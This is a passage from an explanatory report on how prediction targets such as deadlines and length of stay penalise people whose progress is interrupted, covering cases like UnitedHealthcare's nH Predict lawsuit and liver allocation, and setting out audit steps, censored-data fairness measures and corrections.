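In February 2025, a federal judge ruled that Medicare law overrode most of the plaintiffs' claims, but he allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith to continue. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) explains that these two survived because the court could decide them from the insurance documents. The plaintiffs say those documents described clinical staff and physicians as making the decisions and did not mention AI. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's five-stage appeals process because he found that they had suffered irreparable injury and that further appeals would be futile.

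The court may therefore decide the case on who made the decisions, without ruling on whether length of stay is a good measure of need. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many internal records. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that they include the performance and pay records of case managers and medical directors, and all documents analysing or discussing nH Predict. These could show how much the 1% goal mattered. The judge refused to order the release of the source code.

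UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations about the error rate and the tool's role in coverage decisions. It also notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action, which the plaintiffs need before they can represent other patients. The case was still pending in late September, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

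### Discharge help in Chicago

nH Predict's target was a poor measure of need, and managers allegedly used its forecast as a cut-off. In a case from the University of Chicago's hospitals, the main fault was how the hospital planned to use the score. *A fairer way forward for AI in health care* (Linda Nordling, Nature, 2019) describes how data scientists there built a model to predict patients' length of stay, so that staff could concentrate on those close to leaving and remove whatever might delay their discharge.

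The team found that a patient's postcode was one of the best predictors of length of stay. People from poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer than people from richer, mostly white ones. Prioritising patients with short predicted stays would therefore have directed discharge help towards people who were already better off.

Even accurate forecasts could have had this effect. Suppose a case manager has time to help only one of two patients. The first is expected to go home tomorrow, and help would save her half a day. The second has a predicted stay of ten days, partly because nobody has arranged care at home, and help would save him three. Ranking by shortest predicted stay picks the first patient, although helping the second would free the bed for longer. Length of stay is a reasonable target for planning how many beds a hospital needs. To decide whom to help, the hospital,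 like the Austrian employment service, would need to estimate the gain from helping.

### Ventilators and expected duration of treatment

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, US states prepared rules for rationing ventilators in case hospitals ran out. Some plans allowed hospitals to consider how long a patient was likely to need treatment. Disability organisations objected that this would count against people whose disabilities made them slower to recover, even if they were as likely to survive as anyone else.

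In June 2020, the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it had resolved a complaint about Tennessee's plan after the state revised it. Under the revised plan, hospitals were not to give patients lower priority because their age or disability meant they would need more resources or longer treatment.

The argument for considering duration is stronger here than in most earlier cases, because ventilator time is itself the scarce resource rather than a proxy for something else. Suppose every patient has an 80% chance of survival with a ventilator. One machine could treat one patient who needs it for 15 days, or three patients in turn who need it for five days each. The expected number of survivors is 0.8 in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

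The fault was therefore mainly in how the estimate was used. A hospital that ranks patients by predicted recovery time will save more lives if its forecasts are right and enough patients are waiting, but only by repeatedly passing over the same group of people. Whether that is acceptable is a moral and legal question that can't be settled by improving the forecasts. The target would also be at fault if doctors guessed recovery time from a diagnosis without assessing the individual, since many disabled patients recover as fast as anyone else.

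### Five years of benefit from a new liver

The UK's liver allocation score has a faulty time horizon. Since 2018, the national scheme has used a Transplant Benefit Score to help decide which patient on the waiting list is offered a donated liver. Counting only the next five years, the score estimates how long a patient would live with the transplant and how long without it, then subtracts the second figure from the first.

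Suppose Tom is 30 and would live 3 more years without a transplant and 33 with one. Graham is 65 and would live 1 more year without a transplant and 11 with one.

| | Without transplant | With transplant | Full benefit | Benefit within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, 30 | 3 years | 33 years | 30 years | 2 years |
| Graham, 65 | 1 year | 11 years | 10 years | 4 years |

The transplant would give Tom three times as many extra years as Graham, but the score ranks Graham first. Everything after year five counts for nothing, so a young patient gets no credit for the decades that he could gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

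Extra years of life is a sensible target. The short horizon is also partly defensible, because Graham is likely to die sooner if he has to wait. But a score meant to measure benefit should not depend so heavily on urgency unless that is made explicit, and a patient like Tom could keep being passed over for more urgent patients until he became as ill as they are.

As in refugee placement, a longer horizon would rely on outdated data, because records of 20-year survival come from a time when surgery and drugs were different. It would also move livers from older patients to younger ones, which some people would consider unfair. With any finite horizon, someone has to decide how much the years beyond it should count, and the five-year limit in effect valued them at zero.

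## How can an auditor tell that a target is penalising interruptions?

Colleges, lenders and insurers hold the records needed to test whether a target penalises interruptions, so outsiders have mostly had to infer harm from how the label works. An auditor with access to those records can test the target directly by listing the missing and unfinished outcomes, recalculating the labels, scoring pairs of records that differ only in a pause, and finding out what later happened to the people marked as failures.

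### Why the usual checks miss the problem

Auditors usually compare a model's accuracy and error rates between groups. Suppose that 80 of 100 parents and 80 of 100 other students could finish the bookkeeping course in 12 months of active study, but pauses push ten of those 80 parents past the deadline of 12 calendar months. The label then records 70 parents and 80 other students as successful. A model that picks exactly those 150 students makes no errors in either group when auditors check it against the label. If they count only active study time, the model misses ten of the 80 capable parents and none of the other capable students.

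Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe the same weakness in hiring, where a company might test a model for fairness against the performance reviews it trained the model to predict. They judged that more than two-thirds of 14 datasets commonly used to study fairness had a target with this kind of problem.

An auditor who suspects that some labels are wrong can still calculate how much the errors might matter. Suppose a less accurate model selects 63 of the 70 parents labelled as successes, or 90%, and the same share of the other students labelled as successes. If the auditor counts the ten mislabelled parents as successes too, the true rate for parents is 79% if the model rejected all ten and 91% if it selected them all. Parents could therefore be at a disadvantage of as much as 11 percentage points even though the measured rates are equal.

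Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for criminal justice, where arrests stand in for offences. They found that even small biases in the labels can call a conclusion about fairness into question. Fawkes and colleagues extended the approach to other fairness measures and to people missing from the data. They tested a model designed to have equal error rates on the Adult income dataset. With 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, the range of possible results included the worst possible one. This range allows for the worst case, and an auditor who knows more about the errors can narrow it.

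An auditor can compare the share of each group that the model selects. This measure does not use the label, and Fawkes and colleagues found it the most robust. In the first example, the model selects 70% of parents and 80% of others. The comparison shows a gap, but not whether pauses caused it.

### Step one: list who has no outcome, and why

Many databases record the same "no" for people who tried and failed, paused, lost touch or had their files closed by the organisation. The auditor needs to count each of these groups separately, along with competing events such as deaths. *Competing Risks* (2025) shows that treating competing events as censoring can distort risk estimates by different amounts in different groups, even when the data are otherwise unbiased.

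*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how medical researchers often label untested patients as not having the disease. If doctors test one group less often than another at equal risk, more of the first group's sick patients get the wrong label.

Suppose the charity has 200 parents and 200 other students on its course, has kept in touch with all of them, and finds this at month 12:

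| Status at month 12 | Parents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 141 | 151 |
| Not finished, no pause | 33 | 45 |
| Not finished, paused for five months | 26 | 4 |

Of the 59 parents marked as failures, 26 had paused, compared with only four of the 49 other people marked as failures. This is a reason to suspect that the deadline penalises interruptions, though some of the 26 would have missed it anyway. If the table instead showed that the charity had lost touch with many more parents than others, the auditor should trace a sample of those parents before going further, because every later comparison would depend on guesses about the missing people.

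### Step two: recalculate the labels

The auditor next checks who would have met the target if the charity had counted only active time. A student who paused for five months needs follow-up until month 17, when she will have had 12 months to study. In this example, 12 of the 26 parents and two of the four others finish within 12 months of active time. Counting them as successes brings each group to 153, so pauses explain the whole gap.

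Trying several deadlines is easier, because it requires only start and finish dates. In the bookkeeping example, the gap between parents and others almost disappears by month 36. This means that the groups differ more in how soon they finish than in whether they finish, but pauses may not be the cause. If parents never paused but studied more slowly, at a rate of 0.10 a month instead of 0.12, the gap would also shrink, from 6.4 points at 12 months to 1.4 at 36. An auditor can distinguish the two explanations only with the active-time labels, which would remove a gap caused by pauses but not one caused by slow study.

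The deadlines should include those that similar organisations use. *Simulation-based optimisation of the timing of loan recovery across different portfolios* (2020) gives a range of six to 24 months for lenders' outcome periods. According to a companion paper, *The loss optimisation of loan recovery decision times using forecast cash flows* (2020), a period can be too short to capture how borrowers move in and out of arrears, or so long that the data no longer represent current borrowers. A result at the longest deadline may therefore reflect older conditions as well as the extra time.

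If the auditor can also retrain the model on each version of the label, the next step is to count the people whose selection changes. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, did this with the synthetic health-care data described earlier, using total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic illnesses as targets. They compared the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. The share of costs or illnesses that these patients accounted for differed by less than five percentage points between models, but the share who were Black differed by more than ten. An organisation that checked only the shares of costs and illnesses might have thought the choice of target hardly mattered.

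Watson-Daniels and colleagues also combined the three predictions with different weights. Changing the weights could alter nearly 5% of selections, compared with about 1% to 2% for switching between almost equally accurate models of a single target. When they selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same whatever the weights. The auditor can therefore concentrate on the people whose selection depends on the target.

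Overall accuracy can also fail to show the effect of a deadline. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) used records of about 16 million clicks on online adverts, some of which led to a purchase up to 30 days later. Models trained on short windows scored only about two points lower, on a 100-point scale of ranking accuracy, than one trained on the eventual outcomes. A drop that small in overall accuracy could still include a large drop for the few people whose outcomes usually come late.

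### Step three: score records that differ only in a pause

Recalculating labels tests the target. To test what a model has learned from it, the auditor can take real applications, make copies that differ only in a pause, and compare the scores. Three versions are more informative than two. Suppose the charity's model uses the time an applicant took over an earlier course, and gives these scores:

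| Version of the record | Time on earlier course | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Seven months of study | 75% |
| Pause added | Seven months of study, five of illness | 66% |
| Slower study | Twelve months of study | 65% |

The model scores the illness almost as if it were slow work. If the second score had been close to 75%, the model would have been adjusting for the pause. The auditor needs to repeat this comparison for many applicants and also try harmless changes, such as rewording, because these also moved scores in the CV tests described earlier.

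A paired test can find no difference even when the target penalises interruptions. The bookkeeping model described earlier had no information about pauses, so adding a pause to a record could not change the score. Instead, the model gave parents lower scores. The auditor could also vary parenthood, part-time work and sick leave, but would probably not think of every input that helps to predict a pause.

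*Individual Fairness under Uncertainty* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that compares real people instead of edited copies. For each person, the test ranks everyone else by how similar their characteristics are, and again by how similar their predicted risk is, then checks whether the two rankings agree. It works with censored records, but someone has to define similarity. If the definition includes elapsed time, Leah resembles a slow jobseeker, and a model that scores her like one will pass. If it includes only active time, she resembles Ana, and the same model will fail.

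### Step four: follow the people marked as failures

Researchers who predict online sales call a case a "fake negative" if the customer buys only after the records close. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) points out that a late purchase can change a label only from no to yes. The auditor can look for similar cases by checking how many people who missed the deadline reached the outcome soon afterwards, and whether this was more common among those who had paused.

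The difference may be small, and easy to miss in a small dataset, even when many labels are wrong. Suppose half of all students finish at a rate of 0.2 a month and half at 0.05. Among students who miss the 12-month deadline, 32% of those who never paused finish in the next six months, compared with 37% of those who paused for five months. The paused group contains a larger share of fast students, but most of the fast students who paused finished before the deadline.

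*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) found that only about 7% of US borrowers who were at least 90 days behind returned to good standing over the next eight quarters. This suggests that the default label usually marks a lasting problem for the average borrower. An auditor would need the same figure for borrowers who fell behind while ill or on leave, which the study does not report.

Waiting for late outcomes works only if people can still reach them. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that late labels merely delay an evaluation if neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model or the label. Otherwise they bias it. If the charity stops funding everyone who misses the deadline, few of them will finish, and the deadline will appear to have identified people who could not finish.

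### Fairness measures for censored outcomes

The four steps count labels and scores. Researchers have also developed measures that compare a survival model's performance between groups without first reducing each outcome to a yes or no. Sonabend and colleagues proposed a simple starting point. They calculate an ordinary measure of performance, $L$, for the advantaged group and the disadvantaged group separately, and take the difference:

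$$F_L = |L_A - L_D|.$$

Sonabend and colleagues deliberately damaged 29 survival datasets to test which of eight measures detect unfairness. In one test they shuffled the inputs of up to 90% of the disadvantaged group, and in another they removed more and more of its members. The measures based on ranking detected both kinds of damage, as did two that score the whole predicted survival curve. Measures of calibration, which compare predicted with actual numbers of events, gave mixed results. The researchers did not alter the outcome times, so their experiment can't show whether any measure would detect a pause recorded as slowness.

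The usual ranking measure is the concordance index, the chance that a model puts two people in the right order. If $R$ is a score that is higher for people the model expects to have the outcome sooner, then

$$\text{CI} = P(R_i > R_j \mid T_i < T_j).$$

An auditor can take pairs of people and calculate how often the model correctly ranks who finishes sooner. A share of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. People who are censored, meaning that contact ended before their outcome was observed, can still count. Suppose a charity tracks how soon students finish. If one student finished in month 6 and the charity lost touch with another in month 9, the first finished sooner. If it lost touch with the second in month 5, the order is unknown and the pair is excluded. Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, calculate the share of correctly ordered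 pairs for each group's members and use the largest difference between groups as a measure of unfairness.

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, go further by separating pairs according to which group each person belongs to. Their group-conditional concordance index is

$$\text{xCI}_{a,b} = P(R_i > R_j \mid i \in a,\ j \in b,\ T_i < T_j),$$

the chance of a correct ranking when someone from group $a$ has the outcome before someone from group $b$. Take six students, with a higher score for those the model expects to finish sooner:

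| Student | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Carer 1 | Finished in month 6 | 0.5 |
| Carer 2 | Finished in month 14 | 0.2 |
| Carer 3 | Lost touch in month 9 | 0.4 |
| Other 1 | Finished in month 4 | 0.9 |
| Other 2 | Finished in month 10 | 0.7 |
| Other 3 | Finished in month 16 | 0.6 |

The model correctly ranks both usable pairs of carers and all three pairs of other students. In pairs that mix the two groups, it is right in all four where the other student finished first, but wrong in all three where the carer did. The overall index is nine correct pairs out of 12, or 0.75, which looks respectable. An auditor who compared accuracy within each group would find nothing wrong, yet a carer would never get a place ahead of a slower student from the other group.

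Wang and colleagues prove that the overall index is always a weighted average of the separate ones. If carers seldom finish first, the pairs in which they do will carry little weight, so poor performance on those pairs will barely affect the overall index.

Censoring leaves some pairs unobserved more often than others, so Wang and colleagues use inverse probability of censoring weighting. If 50% of carers and 80% of other students are still being followed when the first member of a pair finishes, that pair counts as $1/(0.5 \times 0.8) = 2.5$ pairs. The weights again work only if people within each group leave follow-up for reasons unrelated to their finishing times and scores.

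Results from three sets of health data show how much the between-group figures can add:

| Prediction and groups | Within first group | Within second group | First group sooner | Second group sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, men and women | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| The same, without sex as an input | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Stroke, Black and white people | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
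| Cardiovascular disease, men and women | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The first two rows come from 7,874 people aged 50 or over in Minnesota. When a woman died before a man, the standard model ranked the pair correctly only 43% of the time, worse than guessing. Removing sex from the inputs almost eliminated the imbalance. Wang and colleagues then altered two blood measurements to reveal a person's sex, and the imbalance returned (0.77 against 0.46) even though sex was still not an input.

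The last row shows results for PREVENT, the American Heart Association's risk model, on about 20,000 patients. The model ranked women against other women more accurately than men against other men, but it was better at ranking a man above a woman than a woman above a man. Wang and colleagues considered this imbalance fairly small.

A model can show an imbalance between groups without being biased. If men tend to die sooner, an accurate model will give them higher risk scores, which makes it more likely to rank a man and a woman correctly when the man dies first and less likely when the woman does. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that raising one group's scores improves the ranking in one direction and worsens it in the other. Whether the imbalance is acceptable depends on how the model is used, since it matters more for a waiting list than for a cheap service that everyone can have.

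None of these measures corrects the outcome time itself. Ana, Marc and Leah found work after 70, 100 and 112 days, so a model that ranks them in that order gets a perfect score on elapsed time. But Leah's active time was 70 days and Marc's was 100, so the model ranks that pair wrongly on active time. An auditor should calculate the index on both elapsed and active time. The difference shows how much of the model's apparent accuracy comes from ranking people by their pauses.

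### Splitting a gap into its causes

Relabelling can show that pauses explain part of a gap, but groups may also differ in study speed, age and other characteristics. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) shows how to divide the gap between two survival curves into three parts. The direct part runs straight from group membership to the outcome time. The indirect part runs through mediators, which group membership may influence and which in turn affect the outcome. The confounded part comes from characteristics, such as age, that differ between the groups but aren't caused by group membership.

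Let $x$ be the group, $w$ the mediators and $z$ the confounders. The method calculates a survival curve for an imaginary mixture of the groups:

$$S_{d,m,c}(t) = \sum_{z,w} P(T>t \mid x=d, z, w)\, P(w \mid x=m, z)\, P(z \mid x=c).$$

The three subscripts say which group supplies the direct effect, the mediators and the confounders. Changing them from group 0 to group 1, one at a time, splits the total gap:

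$$S_{1,1,1} - S_{0,0,0} = \underbrace{(S_{1,0,0} - S_{0,0,0})}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(S_{1,1,0} - S_{1,0,0})}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{(S_{1,1,1} - S_{1,1,0})}_{\text{confounded}}.$$

Interruptions can mediate a difference in outcomes between groups. Suppose parents on the bookkeeping course pause more often than others (30% against 5%) and study more slowly (0.10 a month against 0.12), but the groups are otherwise alike. By month 12, 36.0% of parents and 24.7% of others have not finished, a gap of 11.3 points. If parents kept their study speed but paused as rarely as the others, 31.1% would not have finished. The direct part of the gap is therefore 6.4 points, and the part due to pauses is 4.9 points.

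From this, the charity can see how much of the gap it could remove by not counting pauses. The remaining 6.4 points may still be unfair, since parents may study more slowly because they have less time each day.

The split is reliable only if nothing unrecorded influences both the pause and the finishing time. An unrecorded chronic illness, for example, could easily cause a break and also slow a student down afterwards. The method would then count some of the illness's effect as an effect of the break. Likewise, nothing unrecorded may influence both group membership and pauses, or both group membership and finishing times. The basic version also assumes that people's reasons for leaving the records are unrelated to their outcomes, after accounting for recorded characteristics.

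Plečko's method is also hard to apply here because it uses characteristics that do not change during follow-up, whereas a pause can begin at any time. Recording whether each student ever paused would therefore create the immortal time bias described earlier. The charity could avoid this by considering only pauses that began in the first month, and only students still on the course at the end of that month, but it would learn nothing about later pauses.

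Plečko applied the method to 249,958 admissions to intensive care in 181 Australian hospitals, including 10,436 admissions of Indigenous patients. Non-Indigenous patients had better survival in the first three weeks, but the gap then narrowed, and after 80 days it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Comparing the two survival curves at six months would have shown almost no difference.

The three parts nearly cancelled out. Indigenous patients arrived with more acute and chronic illness, which lowered their survival by almost three percentage points after 50 days and by more later on. Their younger average age raised it, as did the direct part. Plečko acknowledges that the analysis did not account for living far from a hospital, which could affect several of these factors at once.

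Plečko also examined how soon patients returned to intensive care. Some died first, and whatever made them likely to die probably also made them likely to need readmission. This is informative censoring, so the records alone cannot identify the answer. Plečko's solution is to assume a form for the link between the two times, called a copula, and to vary its strength, $\tau$. If $S(t)$ is the survival curve for the outcome, $G(c)$ the curve for censoring and $H(t,c)$ the chance that neither has happened by those times, then

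$$\varphi(H(t,c)) = \varphi(S(t)) + \varphi(G(c)),$$

where the function $\varphi$ depends on $\tau$. When time is divided into steps, such as weeks, each value of $\tau$ gives an upper and a lower bound for the survival curve, and the bounds draw together as the steps get shorter.

Indigenous patients had a greater need for readmission with $\tau$ set to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, partly because they had been sicker on arrival. The direct effect was too uncertain to interpret. An auditor at the charity would probably need to try negative values too, since students whose care duties make them lose touch early are likely to finish late. If the conclusion held for every plausible value of $\tau$, the missing outcomes would be less worrying, though the form of the copula would still be an assumption.

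### Unrecorded reasons, small groups and privacy

Most of these tests require the dates of each pause and some idea of its cause, which organisations seldom record. Without this information, an auditor can still look for warning signs. Ceccon and colleagues propose training a model on the suspect labels and checking whether it is worse at distinguishing successes from failures for the disadvantaged group, both within that group and when comparing its members with those of the other group. In their experiments, this signal changed when they deliberately altered the labels.

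Pauses may be harder to detect this way because age, sex and health help to predict them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested a related audit on medical images and found that the audit became less sensitive when the model had learned the systematic errors. The paper treats such results as indicators of bias, not estimates of its size, and recommends confirming them with a small set of verified labels.

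The charity could verify a sample by reading files or phoning students. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on checking labels assigned by AI systems, advises that the checker should not see the outcome. Someone who knows that a student failed might look harder for an excuse, or be quicker to dismiss one. The paper also uses a rule of thumb for small samples, which is that if a check of $n$ files finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or 10% for 30 files.

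Some auditors guess people's group membership from other data. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that guessing race turns the estimated gap into a mixture of the real groups' results. The same would happen with carers. If 60% of the people an auditor classes as carers are carers, and so are 10% of those classed as non-carers, a true gap of 20 points will appear as 10 points.

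Small samples are a problem even when the records are perfect. With 200 students in each group, the charity's gap of 4.9 points between parents and others could easily arise by chance. The charity would need about 1,300 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Relabelling is more useful in a small organisation because it identifies which students' labels changed, whatever the sample size.

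Asking for reasons also intrudes on privacy. A student may not want a training charity to know about a miscarriage, a psychiatric admission or a parent's dementia, and may reasonably fear that the information will count against her. If people with the most stigmatised reasons are the least willing to give them, the audit will miss the pauses that most need protection. The relabelling step needs only the dates of the pause and a yes or no answer to whether the student was unable to study. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* suggests using trusted outside auditors or linking records in ways that protect privacy. Either would let someone check the labels without giving the charity the reasons.

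## How can the target be corrected, and when does a correction backfire?

If an audit shows that capable students are being recorded as failures because they paused their studies, the bookkeeping charity can adopt the auditor's active-time label as its target, which records whether each student finished within 12 months of active study. If everyone studies at the same rate, the gap between parents and other students disappears.

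The charity would need the start and end dates of every pause, and if a student paused for five months, it would have to keep following them until month 17. If it stopped following students at month 12, it should treat those who hadn't finished but still had active months left as censored, not as failures.

Counting only active time removes the whole gap only if people return at their old speed. Suppose some students begin with a five-month pause and then work at 80% of the usual rate. Only 49% finish within 12 calendar months, compared with 76% of students who never paused, but 68% finish within 12 active months. The correction reduces the gap from about 27 points to about eight, and the remaining gap still looks like a lack of ability.

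Care can slow people down for years after any formal leave ends. Li (2026), in *Scientist Mothers Working in Childcare Deserts Are Less Likely to Attain Tenure*, followed 12,629 people with doctorates in science, engineering or health who worked at US universities and research institutions. Fathers worked about 1.6% fewer hours than men without children, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between mothers and women without children was 13.5 percentage points larger, or 6.6 hours in an average week. Mothers who worked where childcare was scarce worked even fewer hours and were less likely to get tenure, a permanent academic post, while fathers showed no such pattern. Li's results are correlational, and shorter hours explained only part of the difference in tenure. But they suggest that subtracting a few months of maternity leave would leave much of the effect of care in the target.

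The charity could count a month of half-time study as half an active month. This would help carers who slow down without stopping, but it requires a record of hours as well as dates. Either version would make people with unrecorded pauses look slower relative to those whose times were corrected. A student who quietly stopped work to look after her brother would not get the correction, because she would have nothing like an employee's letter confirming leave.

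### Taking people out of the at-risk set

A survival model can leave people out of the comparison on days when they could not have had the outcome. The most widely used survival model, the Cox model, gives each person the hazard

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{f(x)},$$

where $h_0(t)$ is a baseline hazard that everyone shares and $f(x)$ is a score based on the person's characteristics. Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set out the standard way of learning the score, which is equivalent to maximising

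$$\prod_{i:\,\delta_i = 1} \frac{e^{f(x_i)}}{\sum_{j:\,Y_j \ge Y_i} e^{f(x_j)}}.$$

Each fraction is the chance that person $i$ had the outcome at that moment, given that someone in the at-risk set did. The at-risk set contains everyone who is still under observation and has not yet had the outcome. In this standard version, Leah stays in the set while she is at her father's bedside.

To correct this, let $R_j(t)$ equal 1 if person $j$ is in the at-risk set and not on a pause at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. The likelihood becomes

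$$\prod_{i:\,\delta_i = 1} \frac{e^{f(x_i)}}{\sum_{j} R_j(Y_i)\, e^{f(x_j)}}.$$

In the data, a person who pauses gets one row for each active period. Suppose Leah's pause runs from day 25 to day 66, and a fourth jobseeker, Ivo, finds work on day 60:

| Person | Active after day | Until day | Found work at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| Ana | 0 | 70 | Yes |
| Marc | 0 | 100 | Yes |
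| Leah | 0 | 24 | No |
| Leah | 66 | 112 | Yes |

If all four have the same score, the standard model gives Ivo a one in four chance of being the one who found work on day 60. The corrected model gives him a one in three chance, because it leaves out Leah, who was not looking for work. Not being hired that day therefore no longer counts against her.

Leah still finds work on day 112 in this table, so the analyst also has to decide which clock to use. On an active-time clock, her second row would run from day 24 to day 70, and she and Ana would find work at the same point. That clock suits an outcome that becomes more or less likely with the amount of searching or studying a person has done. Calendar time is better if employers lose interest in people who registered long ago, or if hiring is seasonal.

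The two clocks agree if the hazard is constant. A model that uses the full likelihood would then maximise

$$\sum_i \left(\delta_i \log h - h \int_0^{Y_i} R_i(u)\,du\right),$$

and the best estimate of $h$ is the number of outcomes divided by the total number of active days. For people like Leah, that is one job per 70 days. The uncorrected estimate is one per 112.

This correction needs the same dates as an active-time label, and it assumes that people who pause would otherwise have progressed at the same rate as similar people who did not pause. If jobseekers tend to take a break when nobody is answering their applications, removing the break makes their search look more successful than it was. The dates can also conflict with the outcome. While on leave, a client may receive a job offer from an application she sent earlier. The analyst should then put her back in the at-risk set on the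 day of the offer.

### Modelling the pause as a separate state

Removing pauses from the measured time shows how quickly people progress while active, but not whether they come back. A multi-state model shows both by estimating the rates at which people move between the states "studying", "paused" and "finished".

Suppose students finish at the usual rate of 0.12 a month while studying, pause at a rate of 0.04, and resume at a rate of 0.20, which makes the average pause five months long. If $a(t)$ is the share studying and $b(t)$ the share on a pause, then

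$$\frac{da}{dt} = -(0.12 + 0.04)\,a + 0.20\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 0.04\,a - 0.20\,b.$$

If everyone starts out studying, the model predicts that by month 12, 71% will have finished, 23% will still be studying and 7% will be on a pause. The charity can also change one rate at a time in the model to compare possibilities that a yes/no label cannot separate. The model predicts that 76% would finish if nobody paused, and 73% would finish if help with childcare halved the average pause.

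The charity would need data on enough students who pause and return to estimate the rates. The simple version also assumes that someone who has been away for a year is as likely to return next month as someone who left last week. That is doubtful, given how few Americans return to college after a long absence. An analyst can let the return rate fall with time away, but this requires more data.

A multi-state model can also make discrimination easier, because it predicts who is likely to pause. An organisation that ranks people by their overall chance of finishing on time will identify likely carers more accurately than before and penalise them for their expected pauses. If the charity wants to judge how well applicants study, it should compare their rates of finishing while active and use the predicted pauses only to plan support.

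### Longer deadlines and different outcomes

Extending the deadline for everyone requires no information about pauses. If the charity moved its deadline from month 12 to month 17, the gap between parents and others would fall from 4.9 points to 2.7. An active-time target would remove the remaining gap, but the charity would have to record pauses to use one.

As with refugee placement, a longer deadline means relying on older records. It also does little for people who cannot keep trying, such as a student whose funding stops at month 12. It may even harm people who need a quick result. An employment service judged on jobs found within three years has less reason to hurry for a client who cannot pay next month's rent.

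The charity could stop measuring speed and instead record whether students qualify, or how well they do in the final exam. A lender could record whether borrowers repay in full, and a nursing home could record whether patients can dress themselves. Listing years of experience on a CV instead of dates is a similar change. To use these targets, an organisation needs records of the result itself, and sometimes has to wait a long time for it.

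They also assume that the new measure does not depend on time in some other way. A count of published papers favours people who have had more working months, and an exam mark may fall if knowledge fades during a long break. Only students who reach the exam receive marks, so carers could have a high average even if few of them get that far. The charity would need to look at the share who qualify as well as the marks.

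### Equal predictions of a faulty target

Some methods leave the recorded outcome alone and change how the model learns from it. Do, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization*, tried to make predicted times independent of group membership. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero if a person's predicted time gives no clue to their group. Their training method minimises

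$$-\ell + \lambda\, I(\text{group},\, \hat T),$$

where $\ell$ measures how well the model fits the records, $I$ is the mutual information between group and predicted time $\hat T$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the second part gets. In two health datasets, an ordinary model had overestimated women's risk even though sex was not an input. Do and colleagues report that their method made predictions fairer on several datasets, including when the disparity came from censoring.

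Hu and Chen's method minimises the highest average error in any subgroup above a chosen size, so nobody has to list the groups in advance. In the Cox model, each person's contribution to the likelihood depends on everyone else at risk, which made the method difficult to apply, so they split the training data to separate the contributions. On three datasets, their models often did better on fairness measures than earlier methods but lost some accuracy.

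A newer method, from Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, works on individuals. It compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people,

$$r_i = f(x_i) - \sum_j P_{ij}\, f(x_j),$$

where $P_{ij}$ is larger for people who resemble person $i$ more closely. Training then penalises large differences. The method covers time-to-event models as well as yes/no predictions, and it can identify which individuals the model may be treating inconsistently. But a person who resembles nobody else in the data gets a difference of zero, the same as someone whose prediction matches everyone around them. Zhao and Ng therefore advise reporting how many people have a real comparison. People with unusual, repeated interruptions may well be among those who do not.

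None of these methods corrects the recorded time. Suppose a model predicts the four jobseekers' elapsed times perfectly, at 60 days for Ivo, 70 for Ana, 100 for Marc and 112 for Leah. To make the predictions independent of sex, a developer could predict 65 days for both Ana and Ivo, and 106 for both Leah and Marc. Men and women would then have the same scores overall. Ana's prediction would improve by five days, although she didn't need a correction. Leah would still rank far behind Ana, who searched for as long as she did, and level with Marc, who searched for 30 days longer.

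Training for the worst-off could even increase the harm. If the model makes its largest errors on students who seem able but miss the deadline because of a pause, the method will push it to predict those failures better, so it will learn to give lower scores to people who are likely to pause.

Hu and Chen criticise some earlier fairness measures for using only predictions and ignoring actual outcomes, since a predicted difference in risk between groups may be real. That is a good reason to use recorded outcomes only if the records are right. Plečko adds that statistical measures of fairness cannot separate the causes of a gap, even with unlimited data. These training methods are most useful when the target is sound and the model has learned too little about a small group. When the target itself counts pauses as slowness, they only redistribute the error, as did the adjustments researchers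 tried on the Austrian employment model.

### How extra time widened the gap in academic tenure

US universities have tried correcting a deadline on a large scale. An assistant professor typically has about six years to build a record before the university decides whether to grant tenure, and those denied it usually have to leave. Many universities let new parents stop this "tenure clock" for a year after a birth or adoption. Parents don't have to take leave, so they can keep working during the extra year. Early policies often covered only mothers, but few women used them, partly for fear of seeming less committed. Most universities now offer the extension to fathers too.

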